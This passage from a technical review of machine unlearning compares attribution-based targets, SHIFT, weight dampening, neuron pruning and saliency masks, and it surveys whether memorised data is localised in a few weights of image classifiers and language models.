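The predictions need to include the effects of forgotten examples on each other. Georgiev and colleagues tested a simpler version that subtracts only each forgotten image's effect on its own output. It worked as well as the full version for random forget sets, whose images are mostly unrelated. It did worse for related images, especially on the hardest examples, and multiplying all the effects by a constant did not fix this. In the dog example, the simpler version would set A's target at 6.5 instead of 5.4 and leave the similar dog's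 score unchanged.

### The cost of the predictors

The compute figures for Datamodel Matching include only the fine-tuning, not the training of the models used to fit the datamodels. For the main results, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 of these models on random halves of the data, which is equivalent to about 10,000 full training runs if training time is proportional to the amount of data. They also tried between 1,000 and 40,000 models. Predictions for random subsets of the data kept improving with more models, but the gains in KLoM levelled off, and 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning.

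Georgiev and colleagues treat this computation as a one-time step that serves many deletion requests. Even with 1,000 models, though, a developer would have to handle more than 500 separate requests before the method used less compute than retraining for each one. They tested only one request per model, and note that after many updates the model might drift so far that the datamodels need recalibrating.

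TRAK reduces the compute needed for the predictors by a factor of about 1,000. With TRAK's predictions, Datamodel Matching had worse KLoM scores but still beat the earlier methods by a wide margin. Even the least compute-intensive attribution methods take at least about as much compute as training the original model, so retraining may still be the better choice for a single removal request.

More accurate attribution, such as MAGIC's, should give better targets, but Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on prediction, not on unlearning.

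### Cheaper targets for image classifiers

In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) do not use attribution. For each batch of forgotten images, they draw held-out images with the same mix of classes and average the original model's predictions on them. They then train the model towards this average on the forgotten images, while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. This requires labelled images that were not in the training data, but no extra models. They report results competitive with standard unlearning methods, and membership-inference success rates close to those after retraining.

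These targets are much less specific than datamodel predictions, because every image in a batch gets the same target. If half the batch shows cats and half shows dogs, the target for each image is roughly 50% cat and 50% dog, but a good retrained classifier would usually be confident about which animal each image shows.

### Extending the idea to language models

Georgiev and colleagues left language models to future work because their method needs a separate predictor for every possible class, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each position.

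*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) also trains a language model towards a prediction of the outputs retraining would give, but makes that prediction without data attribution. Its method, SHIFT, applies to data that a model learned during fine-tuning. SHIFT moves the fine-tuned weights halfway back to their values before fine-tuning, then trains briefly on the retain set. This training restores much of what the model learned from the retain set, but what it learned only from the forget set stays weakened.

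SHIFT uses this temporary model only to calculate targets. Since the weights moved halfway back, SHIFT doubles the change in each token's log-probability. For example, if a memorised token's probability falls from 90% to 33%, its log-probability falls by about 1, and doubling that fall gives a target of about 12% before rescaling. SHIFT then trains the fine-tuned model towards these targets on the forget set, while keeping its original predictions on the retain set. It repeats the process four times. Luong and Chen prove that the targets are exact if the network is linear in its weights and the training on the retain set runs to completion.

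They tested SHIFT on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Before building the full method, they tested the estimate alone on the smallest model, where it captured about 80% of the true difference between the fine-tuned and retrained models on the forget set. The estimate also raised the probabilities of correct answers about authors the model had never seen, so SHIFT applies the targets only to the forget set.

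SHIFT differed from the retrained model by an average of 0.019 across nine settings and four measures of forgetting. NPO, a bounded variant of gradient ascent, was the best of eleven other methods, at 0.071. Luong and Chen then doubled the learning rate and trained for longer. On a membership score where 0 matches the retrained model and the original model is near −100, NPO ended at +24, while SHIFT approached 0 without passing it.

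At the standard learning rate, skipping the training on the retain set barely changed the distance from the retrained model (0.015 without it, 0.016 with it). Much of SHIFT's success in that test therefore seems to come from moving back towards the earlier weights. At the higher learning rate, skipping the retain-set training nearly doubled the distance.

The results were less convincing on MUSE-News, a benchmark of real news articles, with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion weights. SHIFT reduced the score for reproducing the text to be forgotten from 0.579 to 0.235, close to the retrained model's 0.202. But the score for answering questions about those articles fell only from 0.644 to 0.572, while the retrained model scored 0.328. The method also can't remove data learned in pretraining unless there is an earlier checkpoint that wasn't trained on it.

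A close match may also depend on which prompts the researchers test. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) warns that comparing language models with a retrained model on prompts used in training can favor models with leftover knowledge. Its main evaluation therefore uses paraphrases that appeared in neither training nor unlearning.

A model can match the outputs of a retrained model almost perfectly and still keep information about the removed data in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on English and Korean, then fine-tuned it to match the outputs of a model trained only on English. The two models' outputs became almost identical on both languages. But when they then trained both models on Korean text, the fine-tuned model learned Korean much faster. A randomly initialised model trained to match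 the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's weights had kept some information about Korean from its original training.

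## Pruning or shrinking the weights most tied to the forgotten data

A model can match a retrained model's outputs and still keep traces of the forgotten data in its weights, as the experiment with Korean text showed. Weight surgery is meant to remove those traces directly. It scores each weight or neuron by how much the forget set depends on it, then shrinks or deletes those with the highest scores. This can work well only if the forget set depends on a few weights that matter little for the rest of the data.

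Researchers have tried to remove very different things with these methods, from a single phone number to a whole class of images or the ability to write code. Success with one kind of target is weak evidence that a method will work on another. Most of the successes involve classes and capabilities, but privacy requests usually concern single examples.

### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, shrink weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. Their method, SSD, measures this with Fisher importance, the average squared gradient for a weight. For weight $\theta_i$ and a dataset $S$, it is

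$$I_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z \in S}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(\hat\theta; z)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

SSD computes this once over all the training data, giving $I_D$, and once over the forget set, giving $I_F$. It changes a weight only if $I_F > \alpha I_D$, and multiplies each selected weight by

$$\min\left(\frac{\lambda I_D}{I_F},\, 1\right).$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$, which sets how specialised a weight must be before SSD changes it, and $\lambda$, which sets how much of the weight's value SSD keeps.

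Suppose $\alpha = 10$, $\lambda = 1$, and a weight of 0.8 has an importance of 2 over all the data and 40 over the forget set. Since 40 is more than 10 × 2, SSD multiplies the weight by 2/40, reducing it to 0.04. If the importance over the forget set were 15, SSD would leave the weight at 0.8.

SSD always shrinks a selected weight to less than $\lambda/\alpha$ of its original value, which is a tenth with these settings. It therefore nearly deletes the weights it selects, and it treats a weight just above the threshold very differently from one just below it.

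Because the comparison uses all the training data instead of the retain set, the developer can compute $I_D$ once and then discard the data. But this also limits the size of the forget set. If the forget set makes up a share $p$ of the data, $I_F$ can't exceed $I_D/p$. With $\alpha = 10$, the rule therefore can't select any weight once the forget set reaches a tenth of the data, which is the size of one class in CIFAR-10.

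Foster and colleagues compared SSD with retraining on several kinds of forget set. Their results for ResNet-18 are below, in percent. A higher membership score means that an attack classified more of the forgotten images as training data. The "rocket" and "sea" subclasses belong to broader classes, whose other images stayed in the retain set.

| Forget set | Accuracy on forget set: original | Retrained | SSD | Membership score: original | Retrained | SSD |
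|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rocket" as a whole class | 80.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| "Rocket" as a subclass | 79.3 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 89.4 | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| "Sea" as a subclass | 96.3 | 91.5 | 75.4 | 90.8 | 52.1 | 21.8 |
| 100 random images | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 72.7 |

SSD did best when removing the whole class. It changed only 1.7% of the weights and took 120 seconds, compared with 1,805 for retraining. Accuracy on the retained classes was 74.5%, between the original model's 76.3% and the retrained model's 72.8%. However, zero accuracy on a deleted class is easy to reach, since blocking that label would also achieve it.

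The "sea" subclass was harder because a retrained model still classifies most of its images correctly. SSD made ResNet-18 less accurate on these images than retraining did. In a vision transformer, a different kind of image classifier, SSD removed too little of their influence, with a membership score of 82.2% compared with 66.0% after retraining.

The test with random images is the closest to a typical privacy request, but it provides little evidence about SSD. The original model already scored almost the same as the retrained one, so leaving the network unchanged would have looked about as successful. SSD also lowered accuracy on the retained data from 90.7% to 88.7%.

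### Why importance is not influence

Fisher importance measures how sensitive the loss on some data is to a weight's current value. It doesn't measure how training on that data changed the weight, or what the weight would have been without that training.

In the earlier model with two weights, the second example's gradient is zero after training, so its Fisher importance is zero too. SSD would leave $\theta_2$ at 1, although retraining without the example would leave it at 0.

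A weight can also be important to an example that did little to shape it. Suppose a network learned to recognise fur from thousands of cat photographs and now labels nearly all of them confidently, so their gradients are small. One blurred photograph may still have a large gradient for the same weights. The ratio of importances would then be high even if removing the blurred photograph from training barely changed those weights.

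Shrinking a weight towards zero also may not bring it closer to its retrained value. When the model with a single weight is trained on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the weight is 4 and the squared gradients are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36. The weight's importance over all the data is their mean, 10, and its importance to the 10 is 36. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, removing the 10 by SSD would shrink the weight to 1.11, well below the retrained value of 2.5. Removing the 1 should raise the weight to 4.75, but SSD can never increase a weight. The influence function moves the weight in the right direction in both cases because it keeps the sign of the gradient, which squaring discards.

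### Sensitivity to settings and training seeds

Foster and colleagues searched for good values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ on two forget sets, running 50 trials on each. They used $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$ for all the CIFAR tests with ResNet-18. For face recognition, where the classes resemble each other more, they used $\alpha = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. For the vision transformer, they changed $\alpha$ to 5 for whole classes and 25 for subclasses. They warn that poor settings can badly damage the model after repeated requests, and that even with good settings SSD can handle only a limited number of requests before accuracy falls.

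The same settings can also give very different results on networks that differ only in their training seed. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained ResNet-18 with 75 seeds on each dataset and ran several unlearning methods ten times on every trained network. When SSD deleted a whole class, the variance in retained accuracy between training seeds averaged 120, or a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points for fine-tuning on random labels. Running SSD repeatedly on one trained network, as many studies do, would miss this variation.

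Lanyon and colleagues also found an error in the original SSD code. It averaged the gradients in each batch and then squared the result, instead of squaring each example's gradient before averaging. If two images have gradients of 3 and −3 for a weight, the average squared gradient is 9, but the square of the average is 0. The computed importance therefore depended on which images shared a batch.

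Correcting the error made retained accuracy more consistent, especially when SSD deleted a subclass. But accuracy on deleted classes became much less consistent, with a standard deviation of about 21 points between training seeds. With that much variation, estimating the average accuracy on a deleted class to within half a point would take about 7,000 trained networks. Lanyon and colleagues had kept the old values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, so better settings might reduce the variation.

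*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) presents a later variant that avoids the need for labels by replacing Fisher importance with a measure of how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's output. In Lanyon and colleagues' corrected version, retained accuracy varied by only about 0.25 points between training seeds when whole classes were deleted, but accuracy on deleted subclasses still varied by about 6.6 points.

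### Removing the neurons behind a skill

A neuron computes one number, its activation, from its inputs and passes it on. Deleting a neuron removes all the weights going into and out of it. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, use this to remove whole capabilities, such as writing code. They score each neuron by

$$\frac{\text{average size of its activation on the forget set}}{\text{average size of its activation on the retain set} + \epsilon},$$

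where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Here the two sets are samples of text that represent a skill to remove and skills to keep. They needn't contain the examples from which the model learned.

If a neuron's average activation is 0.6 on code and 0.1 on ordinary text, its score is about 6. Pochinkov and Schoots delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recompute the scores and repeat. Recomputing matters because other neurons may take over a deleted neuron's function.

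Researchers tried to remove coding ability from several language models while keeping their ability to predict general text. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. When they limited the drop in accuracy on general text to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

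The location of the deleted neurons also mattered. In a smaller OPT model, deleting neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, produced a gap of up to 59.6 percentage points between the losses on code and general text. Deleting neurons in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, produced a gap of at most 28.4 points. In a Pythia model of similar size, the two gaps were about equal.

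These experiments show that some neurons matter more for one skill than another, but not how close the edited models came to models trained without any code.

Removing one skill can damage others, partly because a neuron rarely serves only one purpose. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) found neurons in Gemma-2B that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers in mathematics problems. Deleting such a neuron to remove coding would also affect arithmetic.

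Li and colleagues instead propose detecting when the pattern of activations resembles that of the unwanted skill, and then refusing to answer. In most of their tests, this reduced performance on the target skill by more than 80%, and on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. But this method only filters the output and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Removing neurons that reproduce private text

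In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) removed neurons to target specific pieces of private information. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on emails from the company Enron. They then tried to make it forget 20 phone numbers it had memorised, and ran similar tests with names and passages of text.

To find the neurons responsible, they scale one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $\beta$ in 20 steps, and measure at each step how the log-probability of the private text $Y$ changes with the activation $a$. The neuron's score is

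$$\frac{\beta}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\left.\frac{\partial \log P(Y)}{\partial a}\right|_{a = j\beta/20}.$$

This sum approximates how much the log-probability would fall if that neuron alone were switched off. For example, if the slope stays at 0.5 and the normal activation is 2, the sum is 1, so switching off the neuron would reduce the probability of the text to about 37% of its former value. DEPN ranks the neurons for each piece of text, combines the rankings by voting, and sets the chosen neurons' activations to zero.

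Deleting 200 neurons reduced the average exposure of the phone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78 and barely affected the model's predictions on other emails. An exposure of 9.78 still places the true number in roughly the top 0.1% of all possible numbers. A BERT model never trained on the emails scored 1.58. That model wasn't trained on the retained emails either, so it isn't a true retrained reference, but the difference shows that DEPN left much of the memorisation in place.

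Deleting 200 neurons at random reduced exposure to 12.48, a drop about half as large as DEPN's. Much of DEPN's effect therefore came from general damage to the network rather than from finding the right neurons.

The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. In a test with phone numbers that followed "Contact me at" in the training data, DEPN reduced exposure from 12.52 to 9.77 when the prompt used that wording, but only from 13.41 to 12.96 when it used "My phone number is". The deleted neurons may have helped the model connect the original wording to the number, while other neurons still supported recall from different prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) reports a similar pattern across languages. Switching off neurons tied to leakage in one language only slightly reduced leakage from prompts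 in another, and switching off neurons shared between languages had the largest effect.

DEPN also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Wu and colleagues deleted 2,000 neurons for 1,000 phone numbers, but average exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.07 to 3.81 on other emails. It was 3.11 after they deleted 200 neurons for 20 phone numbers.

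### Masks that limit further training

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the forget set to choose which weights to train, rather than shrinking or deleting weights. It computes the gradient of the average loss on the forget set and selects the half of the weights whose gradients are largest in absolute value. It then fine-tunes only those weights, with random wrong labels on the forget set and correct labels on the retain set.

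The selected weights are not necessarily specific to the forget set. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the summed gradients of the forget set and the retain set are equal and opposite, so computing the mask from the retain set would select the same weights. The mask shows only where removing the forget set would first disturb this balance.

Fan and colleagues tested how well SalUn forgets random images, whole classes, and concepts in image generators. When they used it to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, the resulting ResNet-18 differed from one retrained without those images by an average of 1.15 percentage points across three accuracy measures and a membership score. Fine-tuning all the weights with random labels gave an average difference of 7.15 points.

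Nearly all of this improvement came from the membership score, measured here as the share of forgotten images that an attack judged not to be training data. It was 12.9% after retraining, 14.4% with SalUn and 37.4% without the mask. Accuracy on the forget set was 94.8% after retraining, 97.2% with SalUn and 92.4% without the mask, so both versions differed from retraining by 2.4 points, in opposite directions.

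The mask helped less with other unlearning methods. It reduced the average difference from 4.12 to 4.06 for gradient ascent and from 4.06 to 3.57 for an influence-based update. The best mask size also depended on the forget set. Selecting too many weights made the model forget more than retraining did, while selecting too few left too much of the forget set's influence in the model. For larger random forget sets, selecting fewer weights worked better.

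On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, SalUn's average difference from retraining rose to 6.10 points. It still labelled 72.2% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 63.6% for the retrained model. The September 2026 tests by Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues roughly reproduced SalUn's good result on random deletion from CIFAR-10.

### Compensating for deleted weights

Deleting a weight usually damages the network less if the other weights adjust to compensate. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 method for compressing networks, calculates both the damage and the best adjustment. At a minimum of the loss, changing the weights by $\Delta$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Deleting weight $\theta_i$ means that its own change must be $-\theta_i$, but the other weights are free to move. The change that raises the loss least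 is

$$\Delta = -\frac{\theta_i}{[H^{-1}]_{ii}}\,H^{-1}e_i,$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $H^{-1}e_i$ is column $i$ of the inverse Hessian. Substituting this into the formula for the loss gives the weight's saliency:

$$\frac{\theta_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

To compress a network, a developer deletes the weights with the lowest saliency first.

Suppose a network has weights 0.5 and 1, each with curvature 1, and an interaction of 0.8 between them in the Hessian. Deleting the first weight without adjusting the second raises the loss by 0.125. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the first weight and raises the second from 1 to 1.4, which limits the increase to 0.045. The second weight can largely replace the first because the two have similar effects.

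Influence functions use the same inverse Hessian as Optimal Brain Surgeon to limit damage to the overall fit, but multiply it by a forgotten example's gradient. Both methods therefore have trouble with nearly flat losses and large Hessians. Optimal Brain Surgeon starts from a weight to delete, and its formulas don't include a forget set, so a developer needs another way to choose the weights for unlearning. The Hessian should also come from data the developer wants to protect, since including the forget set would help preserve the model's fit to it.

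Maheri, Davidson and Haddadi (2025), in *Poster*, combined this adjustment with Pochinkov and Schoots's neuron scores to try to remove the ability to recognise birds from a vision transformer that a user had fine-tuned on sketches of other subjects. Deleting 2% of the weights in its feed-forward layers reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 60.5% on birds and from 71.5% to 69.4% on the user's sketches. Adjusting the other weights, using curvature estimated from the sketches, raised accuracy on the sketches to 70.9% and lowered accuracy on birds to 59.5%.

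The adjustment repaired most of the damage to the user's task, but the removal was far from complete. Maheri and colleagues did not compare the result with a retrained model.

### Pruning before unlearning

Pruning can also prepare a network for another unlearning method. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) first delete the 95% of weights closest to zero, without trying to target the forget set. They then apply an existing unlearning method to the remaining weights. They tested this on whole classes and on a random 10% of the images, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. These are the average differences from a retrained model, in percentage points, over three accuracies and a membership score:

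| Unlearning method | Whole class: all weights | Whole class: 95% deleted | Random images: all weights | Random images: 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 25.78 | 11.50 | 2.74 | 1.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.12 | 6.41 | 4.26 | 3.05 |
| Fisher noise | 5.32 | 1.98 | 5.08 | 4.50 |
| Influence-based update | 5.41 | 1.10 | 4.07 | 3.08 |

Pruning brought every method closer to retraining, but the gains were smaller for deleting random images than for most class deletions. After pruning, fine-tuning still left the model with 26.4% accuracy on the deleted class, compared with 0% after retraining.

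Jia and colleagues compare each pruned model with a retrained model that is also pruned, so the reference changes too. In the class test, pruning reduced the retrained model's accuracy on new images from 94.8% to 91.8%. A pruned model can therefore be closer to this reference without being closer to the full network a developer would have got by retraining.

Jia and colleagues explain the improvement with a bound on the distance between the weights after gradient ascent and after retraining. Ignoring constants, the bound is

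$$\eta^2\,t\,\lVert m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_0)\rVert\,\sigma(m),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $t$ the number of training steps, and $\theta_t - \theta_0$ how far training moved the weights. The mask $m$ keeps only the unpruned weights, and $\sigma(m)$ is their largest curvature. Pruning leaves fewer weights that can differ, and it may also remove the directions with the highest curvature. But this is only an upper limit for one method, so a lower value doesn't guarantee that the actual distance shrinks.

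They also propose a version without a separate pruning step. It fine-tunes the full network on the retain set with a penalty on the total absolute size of the weights, which pushes unimportant weights towards zero. When the images to forget were chosen at random, starting with a strong penalty and gradually reducing it brought accuracy on the forget set within 0.06 points of retraining. However, accuracy on new images was still 3.2 points lower than after retraining, and 7.1 points lower with a constant penalty.

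The choice of which weights to prune may carry information about the forget set, because it depends on a network trained on all the data. Jia and colleagues tested a pruning method that repeatedly retrained on the full data, and found that unlearning got worse as the method deleted more weights. They therefore preferred pruning methods that depend less on the training data.

In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the weights pruned from a ResNet-18 before and after they deleted 5% of the training data and retrained. With 60% of the weights pruned, the two sets overlapped by about 58%. If that figure is the share of one network's pruned weights that the other network also pruned, two unrelated choices of weights would overlap by 60% on average. Different training seeds could therefore explain the result without any effect from the deleted data.

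Xiao and colleagues propose adding the pruned weights back with new starting values, applying an unlearning method to the whole network, and then pruning it again. At the same level of pruning, the original network was 19.68 away from a retrained and repruned network on their measure. Their procedure reduced this distance to 16.85 with Fisher noise, but left it between 19.3 and 19.7 with the other five unlearning methods they tried.

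They also found that slightly changing the mix of training and test data used to build a membership attack could move its result almost anywhere between 0 and 1. This makes the membership scores in many of these comparisons less reliable, including the score that accounts for most of SalUn's advantage on random images.

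## Whether a training example is stored in a few weights

Pruning assumes that a network stores an example in a few weights that do little else. Researchers test this by switching off the weights a method picks out, then measuring whether the network loses the memorised item and keeps others. They also need to compare the result with switching off random weights, because almost any damage makes exact recall less likely, as the random deletions in the DEPN experiment showed.

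Even if only the chosen item disappears, the test shows that those weights are necessary to produce the item, but not that they hold all the information about it. Some researchers therefore let only certain weights change while the network learns something new, then check whether a method can find those weights.

### Mislabelled images

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. A network can reliably give a mislabelled image its wrong label only by memorising it, which makes memorisation easy to measure.

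Earlier work had suggested that memorisation happens in the last few layers. To test this, the researchers replaced one layer's weights at a time with their values from earlier in training, and found that the final layers were not critical for giving mislabelled training images their wrong labels. They also reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights and retrained only that layer on correctly labelled images. For most layers of a small classifier, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The reset layer was not retrained on those images, so the other layers must have held enough information to restore the wrong labels.

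The results for individual neurons were different. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, Maini and colleagues removed the most important neurons one by one (or whole channels, in convolutional layers) until the network's prediction for that image changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The important neurons were scattered over many layers.

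These results only partly support pruning. A changed answer is weak evidence of removal, because the memorized wrong label conflicts with everything in the image that indicates the right one. Disturbing a few neurons may be enough to change the answer while leaving much of the memory in place. Mislabeled examples are also an extreme case, and few privacy requests concern them.

### Memorised text

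Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five ways of finding the neurons responsible for a memorised passage. They first made a language model memorise sentences about things that became known only in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and trained only the outgoing weights of a random 0.1% or 1% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers until it had memorised the sentence.

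The best method, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons it can switch off while the model still reproduces the passage. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, the researchers planted sentences in 0.1% of the neurons. Hard Concrete found 46% of those neurons when it selected 0.1% of all neurons as candidates, and 82% when it selected 0.5%. Random guessing would find 0.1% and 0.5% of them.

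They then turned to 505 passages that the same model had memorised in ordinary training. For each passage, they switched off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest, and measured how many tokens of the passage the model still predicted correctly. Accuracy was close to 100% beforehand. These are the average falls, in percentage points:

| How the neurons were chosen | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
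|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming (a similar learned mask) | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients (the scores DEPN uses) | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Size of activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| At random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All four methods found neurons that mattered much more to the target than to other passages. The methods that erased more of the target also did more damage to other memorised text. Hard Concrete erased and damaged the most, but it still left the model predicting about 42% of the target's tokens correctly.

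In GPT2-XL, a smaller model, removing the neurons chosen for one passage often damaged the model's recall of related passages. Removing those for one postal address made the model worse at reciting other addresses, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues note that the method may have chosen the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for several related passages. In the second case, no choice of neurons would remove one address without harming the others.

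The researchers also compared removing 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers with removing the same total number from a single layer. Spreading the removals over many layers erased more of the target than removing neurons from any single layer except the first one tested, where removal also badly damaged other passages. As with the mislabelled images, the memory was not confined to one layer.

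### Editing can work in the wrong place

Some researchers treat a successful edit as evidence that they found where the model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly.

The researchers locate each fact by causal tracing. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. They then copy activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

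Next, they used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, changing one layer at a time. If the tracing results showed the best place to edit, facts for which tracing found a strong effect at a layer should have been easier to change there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

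The layer's large share probably comes mostly from the last layer. Average success was above 96% in every other layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing and editing success with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also tried several variants of the task, including erasing a fact. Tracing predicted success best when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, but even then the choice of layer mattered far more.

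An edit can therefore override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Causal tracing locates only the activations that carry information during one calculation, not the weights that produced them.

### Planted personal data

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (July 2026) used planted memories to test whole unlearning methods. They further trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal details, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided 1,200 fictional people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

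Three groups supplied the forget set and three supplied the retain set. The researchers checked whether each unlearning method had changed the weights in the forget groups more than other weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups ranks above a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so a method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5. They tried several ways of ranking the changes and reported the highest score for each method.

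For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, which trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely, scored highest of three existing methods, at 0.515. A comparison method that was given the right weights and changed only those scored 0.915, yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well. How well a method suppressed the addresses therefore showed almost nothing about whether it had changed the right weights.

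To test whether the forgotten details could be recovered, Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models to answer questions about other people's personal details, then prompted the models 200 times about each forgotten person. The method given the right weights to edit leaked the fewest email addresses. For numeric details, though, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well, so precise targeting wasn't always an advantage.

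These low scores are consistent with the better results with planted sentences. Chang and colleagues looked for the neurons that held one sentence, in a model where nothing else had changed. In LACUNA, the memories about many people were scattered over individual weights that training on ordinary text was also changing. Two of the three existing methods choose which whole layers or modules to edit, but their changes were no better targeted within those parts. The third, SimNPO, doesn't look for a location. The known location in LACUNA is also artificial, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store a memory in any small set of weights.

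We don't know which weights in an ordinary model store a given training example, and using a second attribution method doesn't settle the question. Even if two methods choose the same weights, both may be wrong.

### Directions that few examples use

A memory might be spread over many weights and still depend on only a few combinations of them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such combinations, or directions, with K-FAC, the curvature approximation also used for influence functions. K-FAC gives two sets of directions for each weight matrix $W$: $v_j$ for its inputs and $u_i$ for the gradients at its outputs. The matrix can then be written as

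$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

and the average curvature along component $(i,j)$ is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how strongly the data use each direction.

The loss on a memorised passage can have very high curvature along some direction, but that direction differs from passage to passage. Suppose that, among a million passages, one direction has curvature 1,000 for a single passage and 0 for the rest, while another has curvature 1 for every passage. The average curvature is then 0.001 along the first direction and 1 along the second. The loss therefore looks much flatter, on average, along directions that matter for only a few examples than along directions that matter for many.

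Merullo and colleagues remove memorised text by keeping the components with the highest average curvature and setting the others to zero. They did this in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, keeping 60% of the total curvature in the chosen matrices. They tested the model on 48-token passages it had recited from its training data, and on the endings of famous quotations. They compared the method with BalancedSubnet, which learns from a forget set which weights to delete, and with deleting the smallest singular components of some matrices, which uses no data. They measured perplexity on ordinary text, and lower is better.

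| Model | Training passages recited exactly (%) | Quotations recited exactly (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| Smallest singular components deleted | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on text like its forget set and poorly on quotations, while the K-FAC edit reduced recitation of both. But deleting the smallest singular components did about as well in this model, so the results don't show that curvature was essential. In a version with 1 billion weights, the K-FAC edit had a clearer advantage on quotations; 27.7% were recited exactly, compared with 39.6%.

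The edit also harmed abilities that depend on precise recall or calculation. Scores on arithmetic-heavy tests fell to 66–74% of their original level, and scores on factual questions without a source text fell to 74–86%. Scores on logical reasoning and on questions about a supplied text stayed above 90%. In one word problem, the edited model set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

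The division between shared and specialised directions is also far from sharp. At one layer, the flatter half of the directions responded only about 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text.

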